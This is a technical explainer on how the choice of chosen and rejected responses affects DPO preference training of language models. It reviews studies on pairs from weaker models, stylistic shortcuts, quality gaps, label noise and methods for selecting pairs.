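With 5,000 problems, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, so single differences in this table mean little, but the order is nearly the same for all four policies. Random text added almost nothing for three of them, although DPO reduced the probability of random text more than that of real programs. When the program answered a different problem, about half or more of the advantage over random text remained. That part of the gain can't come from learning why a particular solution fails.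 Cai and colleagues attribute it to the structure of code in general. It could also come from the small model's style. If DPO trains the policy to avoid names and constructions that weak models often use, the policy moves further towards GPT-4o's way of programming.

The remaining experiment tested whether rejected responses work better if the policy is less likely to write them. Each source wrote eight failures per problem, and Cai and colleagues used the 14-billion-parameter reference model to select either probable or improbable ones. The selected programs had to pass the same share of unit tests and have similar lengths. Improbable failures gave results 0.5 to 1.3 points better than probable ones for all five sources.

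Probability explains only a small part of the advantage of smaller models, though. The original policy scored 59.9% with the least probable of its own failures. It scored 62.9% with ordinary failures from the 3-billion-parameter model, which were exactly as improbable per token. Even with the most probable failures from a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 61.5%, higher than with its own.

The squeezing effect makes improbable rejected responses dangerous, and it is worst for tokens that the policy would almost never write. The rejected responses here were much less improbable than that, which may be why these results seem at odds with the effect. The reference model gave the tokens in the 3-billion-parameter model's failures a typical probability of about 0.75, compared with 0.92 for those in the policy's own. Likelihood displacement did occur in the six runs that Cai and colleagues tracked,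 where the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell by 7 to 11 units. The size of the fall had almost no correlation with the improvement in the success rate, so the displacement was probably harmless in this task.

### Both responses from weaker models

SFT on a weaker model's responses usually makes a model worse, since the model learns to imitate them. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a model can still learn from pairs of such responses through DPO if one response is better than the other. They removed all responses from UltraFeedback that came from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before further training, 56.1 after SFT on the remaining chosen responses, and 64.5 after DPO on the remaining pairs.

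A simpler experiment shows how this works. Geng and colleagues counted the sections with bold headings in a model's answers and treated a higher number as better. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 such sections on average. They then trained it on responses with only two or three:

| Training | Sections in the chosen response | Sections in the rejected response | Sections written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
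| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the number of sections in the examples, while DPO pushed it in the direction of the difference between the paired responses, far beyond any example, until it was turning nearly every word into a heading. The DPO loss contains no target for the number of sections, so nothing in the data limited the increase. Going beyond the examples is useful if more of the quality is always better, but the same experiment shows that a difference of a single heading, repeated across a dataset, can ruin a model's answers.

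Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to ordinary post-training. In the open Tulu 3 recipe, responses come from models with up to about 70 billion parameters and GPT-4o scores them, at a cost of about $10,000. The researchers kept the recipe's prompts and starting model, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced every pair with a response from a small model and one from the next smaller model in the same family, always labelling the larger model's response as preferred. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 57.2.

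| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tulu 3's own data | – | 63.0 |

The best of these small-model datasets did as well as the Tulu 3 data, but some of its gain in mathematics could come from chosen responses written by a model that was better at mathematics. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the starting model scored only 31.2. The other two rows are better evidence for the hypothesis. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 11 points below the policy overall, but its responses still improved the policy by 2 points. The Llama model was no better than the policy at grade-school mathematics, yet its responses raised the policy's accuracy there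 from 76.0% to 81.5%.

Labelling pairs by model size is cruder than using a judge, but the choice made little difference here. For the best dataset, GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based ones in 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9. The recipe also worked about as well as the original preference data for OLMo-2-7B-SFT, averaging 55.0 against 54.8.

Pairs from much stronger models sometimes made the policy worse. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, and this happened with only two. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. The chosen and rejected responses both became less likely under the policy during training. They suspect that the policy was unlearning good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were better than its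 own. A response's strength alone is therefore a poor guide to its value as a rejected response.

### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger model

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, in which a model is a list of weights that sorts inputs into two classes. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosine similarities between the correct weights and those of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. A similarity of 1 means perfect accuracy, and 0 means guessing. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of the three models' normalised weights that point in irrelevant directions. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels can improve it if

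$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle$$

The left side is the useful signal, which depends on the difference between the teachers, not on how good either of them is. The right side measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors resembles the student's existing errors.

If the student has a similarity of 0.7 and the teachers have 0.4 and 0.2, the left side is 0.102. If the errors point in random directions and there are 10,000 weights, the right side is typically about 0.007 in size, so the condition holds easily even though the student is much better than both teachers. Training has to stop at the right time, because after enough steps the student also learns the teachers' errors.

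Language models learn from similar texts and often have the same weaknesses, so their errors aren't random in this way. An error that both teachers make cancels in $e_c - e_r$, but training reinforces an error that the student shares with only the larger teacher. The theorem also uses a simpler loss than DPO, with no reference model. It shows that learning from two weak teachers is possible, but not how often it will work for a language model.

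### Weak pairs for reasoning

Pairs from weaker models can work even for reasoning problems, where a single wrong step may spoil a long answer. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two datasets for training Nemotron-8B, a model that already reasons well. One contained correct and incorrect solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, with a program checking the answers. In the other, the preferred response always came from s1-7B, a small reasoning model, and the rejected one from the smaller s1-3B, and the answers weren't checked. SFT on s1-7B's solutions made Nemotron-8B worse at mathematics, and SFT on DeepSeek-R1's made it better, but DPO on either dataset improved it by a similar amount.

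Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the writer of the rejected responses and used increasingly strong models, up to 49 billion parameters, for the chosen ones. The training problems were all in mathematics, but mathematics scores hardly changed, while scores on science questions and programming rose steadily. The researchers suggest that Nemotron-8B was already too good at mathematics to gain much.

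Lee and colleagues paired solutions from a single 4-billion-parameter model in every combination of right and wrong to find out what Nemotron-8B was learning. DPO raised its average mathematics score from about 71.1% to 73.0% when correct solutions were preferred to incorrect ones, and to at least 71.9% with the other combinations, including incorrect solutions preferred to correct ones. They conclude that most of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not from the final answer.

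Another explanation is that part of the gain does not come from the preference. If training on reversed labels also helps, the model may be benefiting from any training on long mathematical solutions, perhaps because it learns to follow the required answer format more reliably. In Geng and colleagues' experiments on general tasks, however, reversing the labels removed the benefit. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 63.9 to 64.3 when it learned to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model, and fell to 63.2 when the order was reversed. Training on randomly labelled solutions would help to distinguish between the two explanations for the gain in reasoning.

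Choosing pairs by how much their solutions differed in reasoning quality reduced the number of pairs needed. A judge model scored each solution on five qualities, such as whether it used the facts of the problem correctly and whether each step followed from the one before. With solutions from s1-32B and s1-3B, the 5,000 pairs whose solutions differed most in one of these qualities worked at least as well as the full set of 16,500. Selecting by the coherence of the steps gave the most consistent results.

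### When style reveals which model wrote a response

Geng and colleagues' recipe uses the same two models for every prompt. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can go wrong because any tendency that only one of the models has helps to predict the label, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

Suppose that the model behind the chosen responses uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its responses, and the other model does so in a share $p_r$. A classifier that looks only at this feature picks the response that has it, and guesses if both or neither do. Its accuracy is

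$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones have bullet points, only the chosen response has them in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8), and only the rejected response has them in 4%. The classifier guesses on the remaining 32% and gets half of them right, so its accuracy is 80% (64% + 16%). With three independent features that have the same shares, it would identify the chosen response 94% of the time.

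Collecting more pairs doesn't weaken this signal, because the two models still write differently. Overall averages can also hide it. Suppose one model uses a feature in 90% of its mathematical answers and 10% of its coding answers, and the other does the opposite. Across equal numbers of mathematical and coding answers, the feature is useless as a predictor, but within each subject it predicts correctly 90% of the time. A language model can easily tell mathematics from code, so it can use the feature this way.

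Such a shortcut harms training in two ways. DPO partly trains the policy on style, and as in the experiment with headings, the policy may exaggerate that style far beyond the examples. Learning the style also increases the implicit margin, which reduces the pair's weight, so the policy may stop learning from the pair before it has learned anything about correctness.

Curci and colleagues tested this with the prompts from OLMo2-1B's preference dataset. Many models wrote the dataset's original responses, and a language model judged them. The researchers generated responses to the same prompts with five fixed pairs of models from the Qwen3, OLMo2 and Gemma 2 families, and always marked the larger model's response as preferred. OLMo2-1B-SFT averaged 38.75% on four benchmarks before DPO. Training on the original data raised its score by 4.80 points. Training on data from the fixed pairs lowered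 it by 0.14 points on average, and the best pair raised it by only 0.67.

The fixed pairs also did worse on average for the other models in the study:

| Model | Many generators and a judge | Many generators, no judge | Fixed pairs, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +1.45 | +0.55 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.83 | +2.00 | +0.82 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.54 | +0.15 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.52 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

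Two measurements support the explanation that DPO was learning style. During training on fixed pairs, the policy gave the chosen response a higher implicit reward than the rejected one about 27% more often than with the original data, but its benchmark scores improved less. The labels were evidently easier to predict but no more useful. Curci and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features, such as bold text and numbered lists, of answers to grade-school mathematics problems. It ranked a chosen response above a rejected one 83% of the time for one model pair and 100% for another.

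Length was part of the problem for some pairs. The larger Gemma model's response was longer in 87% of cases. But the responses in the two OLMo pairs hardly differed in length, and the results were still poor. All runs used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, which reduces the influence of length.

These measurements don't prove that style caused the poor scores, because the original dataset also used a different judge and a different number and selection of models to write the responses. The third column of the table separates these factors somewhat. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three groups by benchmark scores and, for each prompt, preferred a response from a higher group to one from a lower group. This improved on the fixed pairs for three of the four policies, but it closed at most two fifths of the gap to the original data. Most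 of the original data's advantage must therefore come from something else, probably the judge or better responses. They also ranked the generators by some of the benchmarks that they used for the final evaluation. No test questions entered the training data, but a generator that is good at following instructions may pass on the skill that the benchmark measures.

### Why do fixed pairs work in one study and fail in another?

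Geng and colleagues got excellent results from fixed pairs, but Curci and colleagues got almost no improvement. This may be because the policies that gained most were larger, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, or because the two studies had no fixed pair of generators in common. Qwen2.5's 3- and 1.5-billion-parameter models may have more similar styles than the pairs that failed. Benchmarks and earlier preference training don't explain the difference, because both studies tested instruction-following and grade-school mathematics, and both included policies that had gone through SFT only. According to Curci and colleagues, the developers of Olmo 3 found size-based pairs and judged pairs complementary.

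The learning rate may also matter. For the fixed pairs, Curci and colleagues tried rates as low as a tenth of the lowest one they used with the original data, because higher rates often damaged the models badly. A lower rate limits the damage but also slows learning, which could explain why so many of their results are close to zero.

The programming experiments are harder to reconcile with the idea that generator differences are harmful. GPT-4o wrote every chosen solution and a single small model wrote every rejected one, so style must have predicted the label well. After SFT on GPT-4o's solutions, the policy's own failures were closer to GPT-4o's style, which made style a weaker predictor, yet using them as the rejected solutions gave worse results. This may be because Cai and colleagues used only chosen solutions that had passed their tests and came from a model that was much better at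 programming, so a policy that moved towards the style of those solutions probably moved towards better programs as well. If the larger model in a pair differs from the smaller one mainly in its formatting, learning its style is wasted or harmful. No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly.

Pairs from several models can still lead DPO to superficial shortcuts in safety training, according to *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), as cited by Cai and colleagues. A possible reason, based on the formula, is that pooling helps only if a feature is equally common among chosen and rejected responses. In safety training, the cautious models will probably write most of the chosen ones. If one of their stock phrases appears in 60% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones, it predicts the label 75% of the time, however many models contributed.

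Taking both responses from the same model removes the difference between writers, so both shares in the formula are equal before anyone labels the pairs, and style alone gives an accuracy of 50%. This advantage of on-policy pairs doesn't depend on how probable the responses are, and off-policy pairs have it too if one model writes both responses.

Even when both responses come from the same model, the judge can reintroduce a difference between chosen and rejected responses. Suppose that the model uses bullet points in half of its responses, so that in half of all pairs exactly one response has them. If the judge prefers that response 80% of the time, bullet points end up in 65% of chosen and 35% of rejected responses. They then predict the label 65% of the time. A program that checks answers doesn't reward formatting, though correct solutions may still differ from wrong ones in length or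 layout. A developer can look for such shortcuts before DPO by training a small classifier to predict the label from formatting alone, as Curci and colleagues did. A high score is a reason to inspect what separates the responses, but the programming results suggest that it doesn't always mean the pairs are bad.

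## How does the gap in quality between the two responses affect training?

A developer who has several responses to a prompt can pair the best with the worst, which gives a large quality gap, or pair two at random, which often gives a near-tie. In most experiments, near-ties improve a model less than pairs in which one response is clearly better. But once one response is clearly better, making the other one worse adds little, and extremely bad rejected responses can harm training.

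### How often do near-ties have the wrong label?

Suppose the true rewards of two responses differ by 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators prefer the better response 55% of the time, so 45% of the labels are wrong. All pairs have the same weight at the start of DPO, so if 100 such pairs bear on the same question, the 45 wrong labels cancel 45 correct ones, and the policy learns about as much as it would from 10 correctly labelled pairs. With a gap of 2, only 12% of the labels are wrong, which leaves a surplus of 76 correct labels in 100.

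Adding annotators helps much more when the gap is large. With a gap of 2, a majority of three annotators picks the better response 96% of the time. With a gap of 0.2, it takes about 270 annotators to reach 95%.

### Near-ties contain the most statistical information

Statistically, however, small gaps seem more informative. If annotators prefer one response with probability $p$, a single label gives $p(1-p)$ information about the size of the gap, which is highest at a tie. Increasing the gap from 0 to 1 raises the preference rate from 50% to 73%, which is easy to notice in a set of labels, while increasing it from 4 to 5 raises the rate only from 98.2% to 99.3%.

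| True gap | Wrong labels | Surplus of correct labels in 100 | Information per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 10 | 0.248 |
| 1 | 27% | 46 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 12% | 76 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 2% | 96 | 0.018 |

Both columns on the right are correct, but they measure different things. A hundred labels estimate a gap of 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.2, and a gap of 2 with a standard error of about 0.3. The first estimate is more precise, but its error is about as large as the gap itself, so we can't be sure which response is better. When the gap is 2, the same number of labels easily shows which is better.

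The information in a label also depends on how much the two responses differ. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a label's information about a feature's weight is $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference in that feature. A friendly but vague answer and a precise but curt one may be equally good, and labels on such a pair show how annotators weigh friendliness against precision. If two answers are instead nearly the same, and their features differ by only a tenth as much, each label contains a hundredth of the information.

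*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs by their gap in implicit reward rather than in quality. It keeps the pairs with the smallest gaps, because these have the largest gradients. In tests covering four datasets, training on 10% of the data selected this way matched training on the full set. This result seems to favour close pairs, but a small implicit gap shows only that a DPO-trained model barely separates the two responses. Their quality may still differ clearly, in which case the pair is useful and the model hasn't learned it yet.

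### DPO treats a near-tie like a clear win

The statistical argument assumes that training uses labels to estimate how large the gap is. DPO can't do this, because it usually has only one label per pair. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, explain what follows from this. If a share $q$ of annotators preferred the first response, the DPO loss for that pair is lowest when the implicit margin is

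$$m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If a share $q$ = 80% of annotators prefer one response, the loss is lowest when the implicit reward margin in that response's favour is 1.39. With a single label, $q$ is always 1 or 0, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows in the labelled direction and has no minimum. Training therefore pushes the margin up without limit for a near-tie as well as for a clear win. If annotators would split 55% to 45%, a single label favours the less popular response 45% of the time, and the margin then grows in the wrong direction.

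A larger beta doesn't prevent this, because an infinite reward gap divided by any beta is still infinite, so the best policy gives the losing response zero probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrated the problem with three possible responses and a single label for each of the three pairs. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave nearly all the probability to the response that had won both its comparisons, at every strength of regularisation they tried. They suggest that RLHF suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its estimated gaps finite.

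Their alternative, IPO, replaces the unlimited margin with a fixed target. For one labelled pair, its loss is

$$\Big(\rho_w - \rho_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

where $\tau$ plays the role of beta. If $\tau$ is 0.1, training stops widening the difference between the log-ratios when it reaches 5. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the underlying objective as the average probability of beating a sampled response, minus a KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so there is a limit to what the policy can gain by moving away from the reference model. The objective behind DPO uses log-odds instead, and these have no limit. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

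IPO limits the damage from a wrong label, but with one label per pair it doesn't distinguish near-ties from clear preferences either. The target for the difference between the log-ratios is 5 whether 80% or 55% of annotators would agree with the label. If many annotators label the same pair, their labels average out, and the target becomes 3 at 80% agreement and 0.5 at 55%. A fixed target also doesn't protect skills unrelated to the preference data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, with either DPO or IPO, significantly lowered scores on benchmarks for common sense and mathematics.

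Real DPO runs don't reach the infinite margin, because developers usually stop after one to three passes through the data. A language model also uses the same weights for all pairs, so opposite labels on similar pairs partly cancel, much as they would if several people had labelled one pair. This cancelling helps while the model is learning general patterns, but once it starts to memorise individual pairs, it learns the wrong labels too. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested only toy problems with a handful of responses, so their experiments don't show how soon this happens in a language model.

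### Judge models make systematic errors on close calls

A judge model's bias, such as a preference for long answers, is most likely to cause mislabelling when the true gap is small. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the score of the longer response. It will mislabel every pair in which the shorter response is better by less than 0.5, but never a pair with a true gap of 2.

The size of a gap also depends on which model measures it. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs made up of the best and worst of several responses, as scored by one reward model. Many of these pairs were ambiguous by the scores of a second reward model with similar benchmark results. The correlation between a reward model's gaps in UltraFeedback and the implicit reward gaps of a small DPO-trained model was even weaker. Many pairs with a large gap on one measure had a near-zero or reversed gap on the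 other.

Near-ties cause a further problem if the two responses are almost identical. Pan and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of seeing a response as the chosen and as the rejected one. If these are equal, the ratio is 1 and the policy stays at the reference model. Pan and colleagues assume that the chosen and the rejected response are drawn independently, which isn't true when an annotator sorts two samples. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this, since nothing can be learned from two sets of responses that look the same. Similar responses can also cause likelihood displacement. Similarity is not the same as a small gap, though, because two mathematical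 solutions may differ in only one digit and yet one is right and the other wrong.

### How noisy labels shrink what the model learns

Deng and colleagues show mathematically how label errors weaken training. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the judge sees the true gap plus a random error. Because the sigmoid flattens at large gaps, overstating a gap raises the preference rate less than understating it by the same amount lowers it.

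For example, suppose the true gap is 2 and the error is +2 or −2 with equal probability. The judge sees either a gap of 4, which gives a preference rate of 98%, or a gap of 0, which gives 50%. The average is 74%, and a model trained on these labels would learn a gap of about 1.05 instead of 2. Errors therefore move the learned weights towards zero, which Deng and colleagues call *parameter shrinkage*. Their proof requires errors that are small compared with the gap, but the result also holds for larger errors if they are equally likely in both directions. With the same errors, a true gap of 6 would shrink only to about 4.7, so the gap shrinks proportionally less for clear pairs.

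Noisy pairs do more harm by changing the ranking of responses than by shrinking the gaps between them. The ranking changes because the errors are unevenly distributed. If all gaps shrank by half, the developer could halve beta and get the original policy back, because the optimal policy depends only on the reward divided by beta.

Deng and colleagues recommend training on the pairs with the largest measured gaps. Fewer of these pairs are mislabelled, but the judge has exaggerated the gap in many of them, which inflates the learned weights and offsets the shrinkage. They add that the weights can grow without limit if the selected pairs never contradict one another, so training needs regularisation or early stopping. IPO is also meant to prevent this unlimited growth.

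### What happened when researchers selected clear pairs

To test this, Deng and colleagues measured every pair's gap with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and with the implicit rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model that they had trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. Their method, BeeS, turns each gap into a rough probability that the label is correct and combines the two:

$$P = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

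Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5, so a pair ranks highly only if neither measure strongly contradicts the label.

They then trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs selected in different ways from each of three datasets. Near-zero gaps were those between −1 and 1. A negative gap means that the measure ranks the rejected response higher. The table gives win rates with GPT-4 as the judge:

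| Pairs used | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Reward-model gap near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Largest reward-model gap | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Most negative reward-model gap | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit gap near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Largest implicit gap | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
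| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with near-zero gaps did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons. Some of the differences are small compared with the standard errors of about 2 points in the summary and dialogue tests, which used only 400 prompts, but the drop on UltraFeedback is clear. On the Reddit summaries, pairs with the largest implicit gaps also did much worse than random ones, so a large gap helps only if the measure suits the task.

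Training loss did not predict which pairs were useful. It stayed high for near-zero gaps, as expected if the labels contradict one another. It fell as quickly for the most negative gaps, where the labels were consistently wrong, as for the largest positive ones, but training on the negative-gap pairs produced far worse models.

Larger models also benefited from selection. With 6,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, about 10% of the dataset, BeeS gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 30.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.6% for the full dataset and 22.7% for 6,000 random pairs. The result for random pairs shows that the benefit doesn't come from training on less data. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the responses itself, BeeS reached 36.4%, compared with 32.3% for the full dataset. The gain was 6.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but 0.2 for one with 14 billion parameters.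 Deng and colleagues didn't repeat the runs to measure how much the results vary.

On-policy sampling doesn't remove the need for selection. In a further experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went through three rounds of DPO, each with pairs from 20,000 prompts. Training on only the best 5,000 pairs in each round raised the final length-controlled win rate from 44.5% to 48.5%. (The paper's introduction swaps this figure with the raw win rate, 55.0%.)

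### How far apart should the two responses be?

To vary the gap more systematically, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven form 21 possible pairs. The researchers trained four starting models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families separately on each type of pair, which gave 84 policies.

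A chosen response at +2 standard deviations and a rejected one at −2 usually worked best, and small gaps worked poorly. When Xiao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 responses per prompt, they got these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Rejected response | Chosen response at +2 | Chosen response is the highest |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | – | 28.4% |
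| +1 | 35.2% | 42.3% |
| Mean | 46.8% | 48.2% |
| −1 | 48.4% | 48.3% |
| −2 | 50.7% | 49.1% |
| Lowest | 39.4% | 42.0% |

The untrained model scored 23.8%, so even the smallest gap helped somewhat. With the chosen response at +2, moving the rejected one from +1 to the mean added almost 12 points, and moving it from the mean to −2 added only 4 more. These figures have standard errors of up to 1.8 points. The main benefit therefore came from avoiding small gaps. The exact position of the rejected response mattered much less until it became the worst one.

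The standard deviation of the rewards varies by prompt, so a pair at +2 and −2 standard deviations may still be a near-tie if all of a model's answers to an easy question are about equally good. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the two rewards differ by 2, but with a standard deviation of 0.05 they differ by only 0.2, and 45% of the labels would be wrong under the Bradley-Terry model.

### Why best against worst stops working

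A common recipe samples about five responses per prompt and pairs the best with the worst. More samples should improve it, because the best response gets better. But when Xiao and colleagues sampled more responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate soon fell. The last column shows how far apart the best and the worst would be on average if scores followed a normal distribution:

| Responses per prompt | Length-controlled win rate | Expected gap in standard deviations |
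|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.2% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 46.9% | 3.7 |
| 60 | 43.0% | 4.6 |
| 400 | 42.0% | 5.9 |

The win rate was highest when the expected gap was close to four standard deviations, the distance between responses at +2 and −2. The rejected response seems to cause the decline at larger gaps. With 400 samples, replacing the lowest response with the one at −2 raised the win rate by 7 to 11 points. Whether the chosen response was the highest or the one at +2 made little difference.

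Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, since pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best results. Their mathematical explanation is less convincing. They put the reward gap into the DPO loss and argue that the loss saturates when the gap is large, but the loss depends on the implicit margin, not on the reward gap. A more likely reason is that the worst of 400 responses is often obviously broken, for example cut off or repetitive. The policy can learn to avoid such responses without learning what makes a good answer better than an ordinary one. Such responses may also be improbable enough to cause squeezing. Xiao and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

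Their own recipe uses the lowest-scoring of five responses as the rejected one and takes the chosen response from a larger sample. They describe the lowest of five as a substitute for a response two standard deviations below the mean (−2), although on average it would be only 1.2 below. The difference hardly matters, because the results for −1 and −2 were so similar. Results mostly kept improving up to 200 samples, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1% with 400.

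### Is it the gap or the better chosen response?

When a developer selects pairs with large gaps, the chosen responses usually get better too, so either change could explain the improvement. Pan and colleagues separated the two with Tulu-3-8B-SFT and responses from UltraFeedback, scored by a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They built datasets that differed in the average score of the chosen responses, the average gap, or both:

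| What changed | Chosen score | Gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, large gap | −5.15 → −2.98 | 3.45 → 3.54 | 24.3% → 33.0% |
| Better chosen responses, small gap | −6.59 → −3.56 | 1.49 → 1.34 | 21.3% → 28.4% |
| Wider gap, same chosen responses | −2.98 | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6% → 33.0% |
| Wider gap, same chosen responses | −3.56 | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4% → 29.2% |

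Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 8.7 and 7.1 points, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 1.4 and 0.8. The chosen responses' scores and the gap weren't raised by equal amounts, but chosen quality also had the larger effect per unit, adding between 2.3 and 4.0 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for the gap.

The first two rows of the table change both responses, because keeping the gap constant while improving the chosen responses requires improving the rejected ones too. The last two rows suggest that the rejected responses contributed little to the gain. Pan and colleagues also report that a wider gap added 3.0 to 4.6 points when chosen quality was supposedly constant. But in those datasets, the chosen responses with the wider gap scored 0.6 to 1.4 units higher, which could account for most of the effect.

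A further experiment ranked five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt by quality. With the best response as the chosen one, changing the rejected response from the second-best to the worst raised the win rate from 33.6% to 36.5%. With the worst response as the rejected one, changing the chosen response from the second-worst to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the same changes added 1.3 and 5.7 points.

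The smallest average gap in Pan and colleagues' experiment was 1.34, which would give about 21% wrong labels if the reward model's scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale. Their datasets therefore contained mostly clear pairs, and the experiment shows only that widening an already clear gap adds little. This is consistent with the 12 points that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained when its chosen response stayed at +2 and its rejected response moved from +1 to the mean. Pan and colleagues accept that some contrast is necessary and argue that more of it brings diminishing returns.

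They also conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the trained model can become. This goes too far, because Geng and colleagues improved models with chosen responses that were worse than the models' own. The choice of rejected responses also matters. In Cai and colleagues' programming experiments, it mattered which model had written the failures, so a quality score doesn't capture what the policy can learn from a particular mistake.

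### The risks of very large gaps

Selecting the largest measured gaps also selects the judge's largest errors. Suppose true gaps and the judge's errors both average zero and have the same variance. Then, on average, half of any measured gap is error, so a measured gap of 4 reflects a true gap of only 2. The label is still probably right, but if the judge overrates long answers, the selected pairs will exaggerate the value of length.

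Clear and consistent pairs also let the policy move very far from the reference model, especially with a small beta. Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for two epochs on the 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the largest gaps, with a beta of 0.01. The models answered most questions normally but sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 dropped by more than 10 points. For Mistral, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected responses fell from −600 to −4,600. If the starting values are the reference model's, the implicit margin reached 30.

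A lower learning rate or stopping after the first epoch avoided the problem. Large gaps alone didn't cause it, because the same beta worked well when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on clear pairs of its own responses. Training on 3,000 of those pairs worked about as well as training on the full dataset. The failed runs used UltraFeedback's original responses, which came from other models, so the large gap, the small beta and the mismatch between those responses and the model's own may all have contributed.

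## Should near-tie pairs be thrown away?

Discarding near-ties is the simplest way to avoid their many wrong labels, but it wastes responses that a developer has already paid to generate and label. Researchers have also tried training on near-ties with a different loss, labelling them as ties, and correcting their labels during training. The results are hard to compare, because some papers identify difficult pairs from a judge's scores and others from how well a model learns them, and the two methods often pick out different pairs.

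### Discarding pairs that a model can't learn

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that even correctly labelled pairs can harm training if they are too difficult for the model. To measure difficulty, they split the dataset into random halves, train a model with DPO on each half, and compute the DPO loss of every pair under the model that wasn't trained on it. They do this three times and average the losses. A loss above 0.693 means the implicit margin is negative, so what the model learned from other pairs favours the rejected response.

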